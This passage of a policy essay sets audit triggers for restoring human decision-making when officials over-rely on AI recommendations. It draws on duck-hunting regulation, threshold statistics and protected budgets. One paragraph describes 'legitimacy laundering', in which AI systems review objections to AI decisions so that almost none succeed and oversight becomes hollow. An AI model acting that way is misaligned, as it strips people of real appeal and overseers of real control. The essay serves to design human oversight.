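| Indicator | Share of 200 planted wrong AI recommendations that officials catch in a yearly audit |
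| Threshold | Below 70% in two audits in a row |
| Response | Officials decide a third of claims without AI until they catch at least 80% in two audits in a row |
| Who acts | The head of the agency, within 90 days, using money already set aside |

Sahoo suggests a simpler indicator, the rate at which people challenge AI recommendations. A fall in that rate could mean that officials have stopped thinking or that the AI makes fewer mistakes. Planted errors help separate these explanations because the auditors know how many there are.

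If officials really catch 75% of errors, chance alone would put about 4% of audits below 70%. If one bad audit were enough to trigger a response, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 years would be nearly 60%. Requiring two bad audits in a row reduces it to less than 4%, but adds a year's delay and misses more problems. If officials really catch only 65%, a single audit detects the problem about 92% of the time, while two in a row do so about 85% of the time. A sensible compromise is to respond to the first bad audit with something cheap, such as extra training, and keep the expensive response for a second in a row.

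The threshold has to be well above the level the agency wants to avoid, because the catch rate can keep falling while the agency responds. Suppose a catch rate below 58% would be unacceptable and the rate is falling by 3 points a year. The second audit takes a year, hiring takes another, and new staff need two more to become good at the work. The rate can fall 12 points in those four years, so the threshold should be 58 + 12 = 70%. If the rate is falling faster, the agency needs a higher threshold or a quicker response.

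Procedure can take up much of the time available to act, as it has in duck hunting regulation. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) reports that for the 2018–2025 seasons, the final rule came out an average of seven days before hunting began. That process required at least four publications every year. In August, the agency announced a new process in *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). It now issues a memorandum every three years, still reviews the data annually, and updates the memorandum early if previously agreed decision frameworks call for a change. An AI safeguard could work the same way, with the legislature approving the response once and an agency checking the indicator each year.

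**Changes to the indicator.** In 2003, the agency agreed not to close the mallard season while the population was at least 5.5 million. It later stopped counting Alaskan mallards in this total, so it had to adjust the threshold. Subtracting the Alaskan birds gave 5.25 million, but in simulations this made closed seasons 70% more frequent. The agency settled on 4.75 million, which kept the expected results about the same as before. This correction was reasonable, but critics could easily have suspected the agency of moving the threshold to suit hunters. Anyone setting a trigger based on the labor share should specify in advance how to adjust the threshold if statisticians change the definition.

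A new model can also change the response. For the 2022 season, the pintail strategy allowed hunters one bird a day, with a predicted population of 2.50 million. For 2025, a new strategy allowed three, although the latest count was only 1.97 million. The new model may well be better, but if an AI trigger depends on a model, an independent group should approve any change to that model before anyone calculates how it would affect the current decision.

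A 2013 plan allowed the agency to change hunting rules after setting them, but only in "extreme situations". The agency and the states were supposed to define that term together, but hadn't done so by late 2022. When drought hit the prairies in 2021, many biologists doubted that a liberal season was appropriate, but there was no agreed procedure for revising the decision. A trigger should therefore specify who can override it and what evidence they need to do so.

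The trigger also needs a rule for missing data. The pandemic stopped most of the duck surveys in 2020 and 2021, and the agency used model predictions instead. That was sensible because the virus was unrelated to the number of ducks. But if an agency cancels an audit of its own use of AI, the government should treat the audit as failed unless an outside body accepts the reason.

### Keeping the capacity to respond

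A trigger is useless if nobody can carry out the response by the time it is needed. In Sahoo's equation, with complete delegation and the disuse term off, waiting 11 years would leave 72% of the original decision-making capacity in the slow scenario, 40% in the baseline and 17% in the fast one. An agency with only 17% of its capacity left could hardly order officials to decide a third of claims by themselves.

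The people checking the trigger can also lose their independence. Sahoo describes "legitimacy laundering", in which people can file objections, but AI systems review them and almost none succeed. The procedure then makes further delegation look acceptable. To guard against this, human auditors could check a random sample of rejected objections without seeing the AI's conclusions.

Sahoo also proposes separate, protected budgets for institutions that do long-term work. In the paper's simulations, these budgets delay the point of no return from about 18 years to 38. The published equations have no term for budgets, so the figures are weak evidence, but the proposal is still sensible because it would stop a government from spending these budgets on the latest crisis.

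A legislature can also make each delegation expire after, say, five years unless legislators vote to renew it. Officials would then get their authority back if the legislature did nothing. An expiry date only helps if officials can still do the work, so the agency would have to keep some of them in practice throughout.

Keeping officials in practice is also easy to reverse, since the agency can stop if the danger turns out to be small. If it costs a twentieth of the loss it would avoid, the basic rule justifies it once the probability of a self-reinforcing loop is above 5%. In the running example, that probability was already 50% before the first reading.
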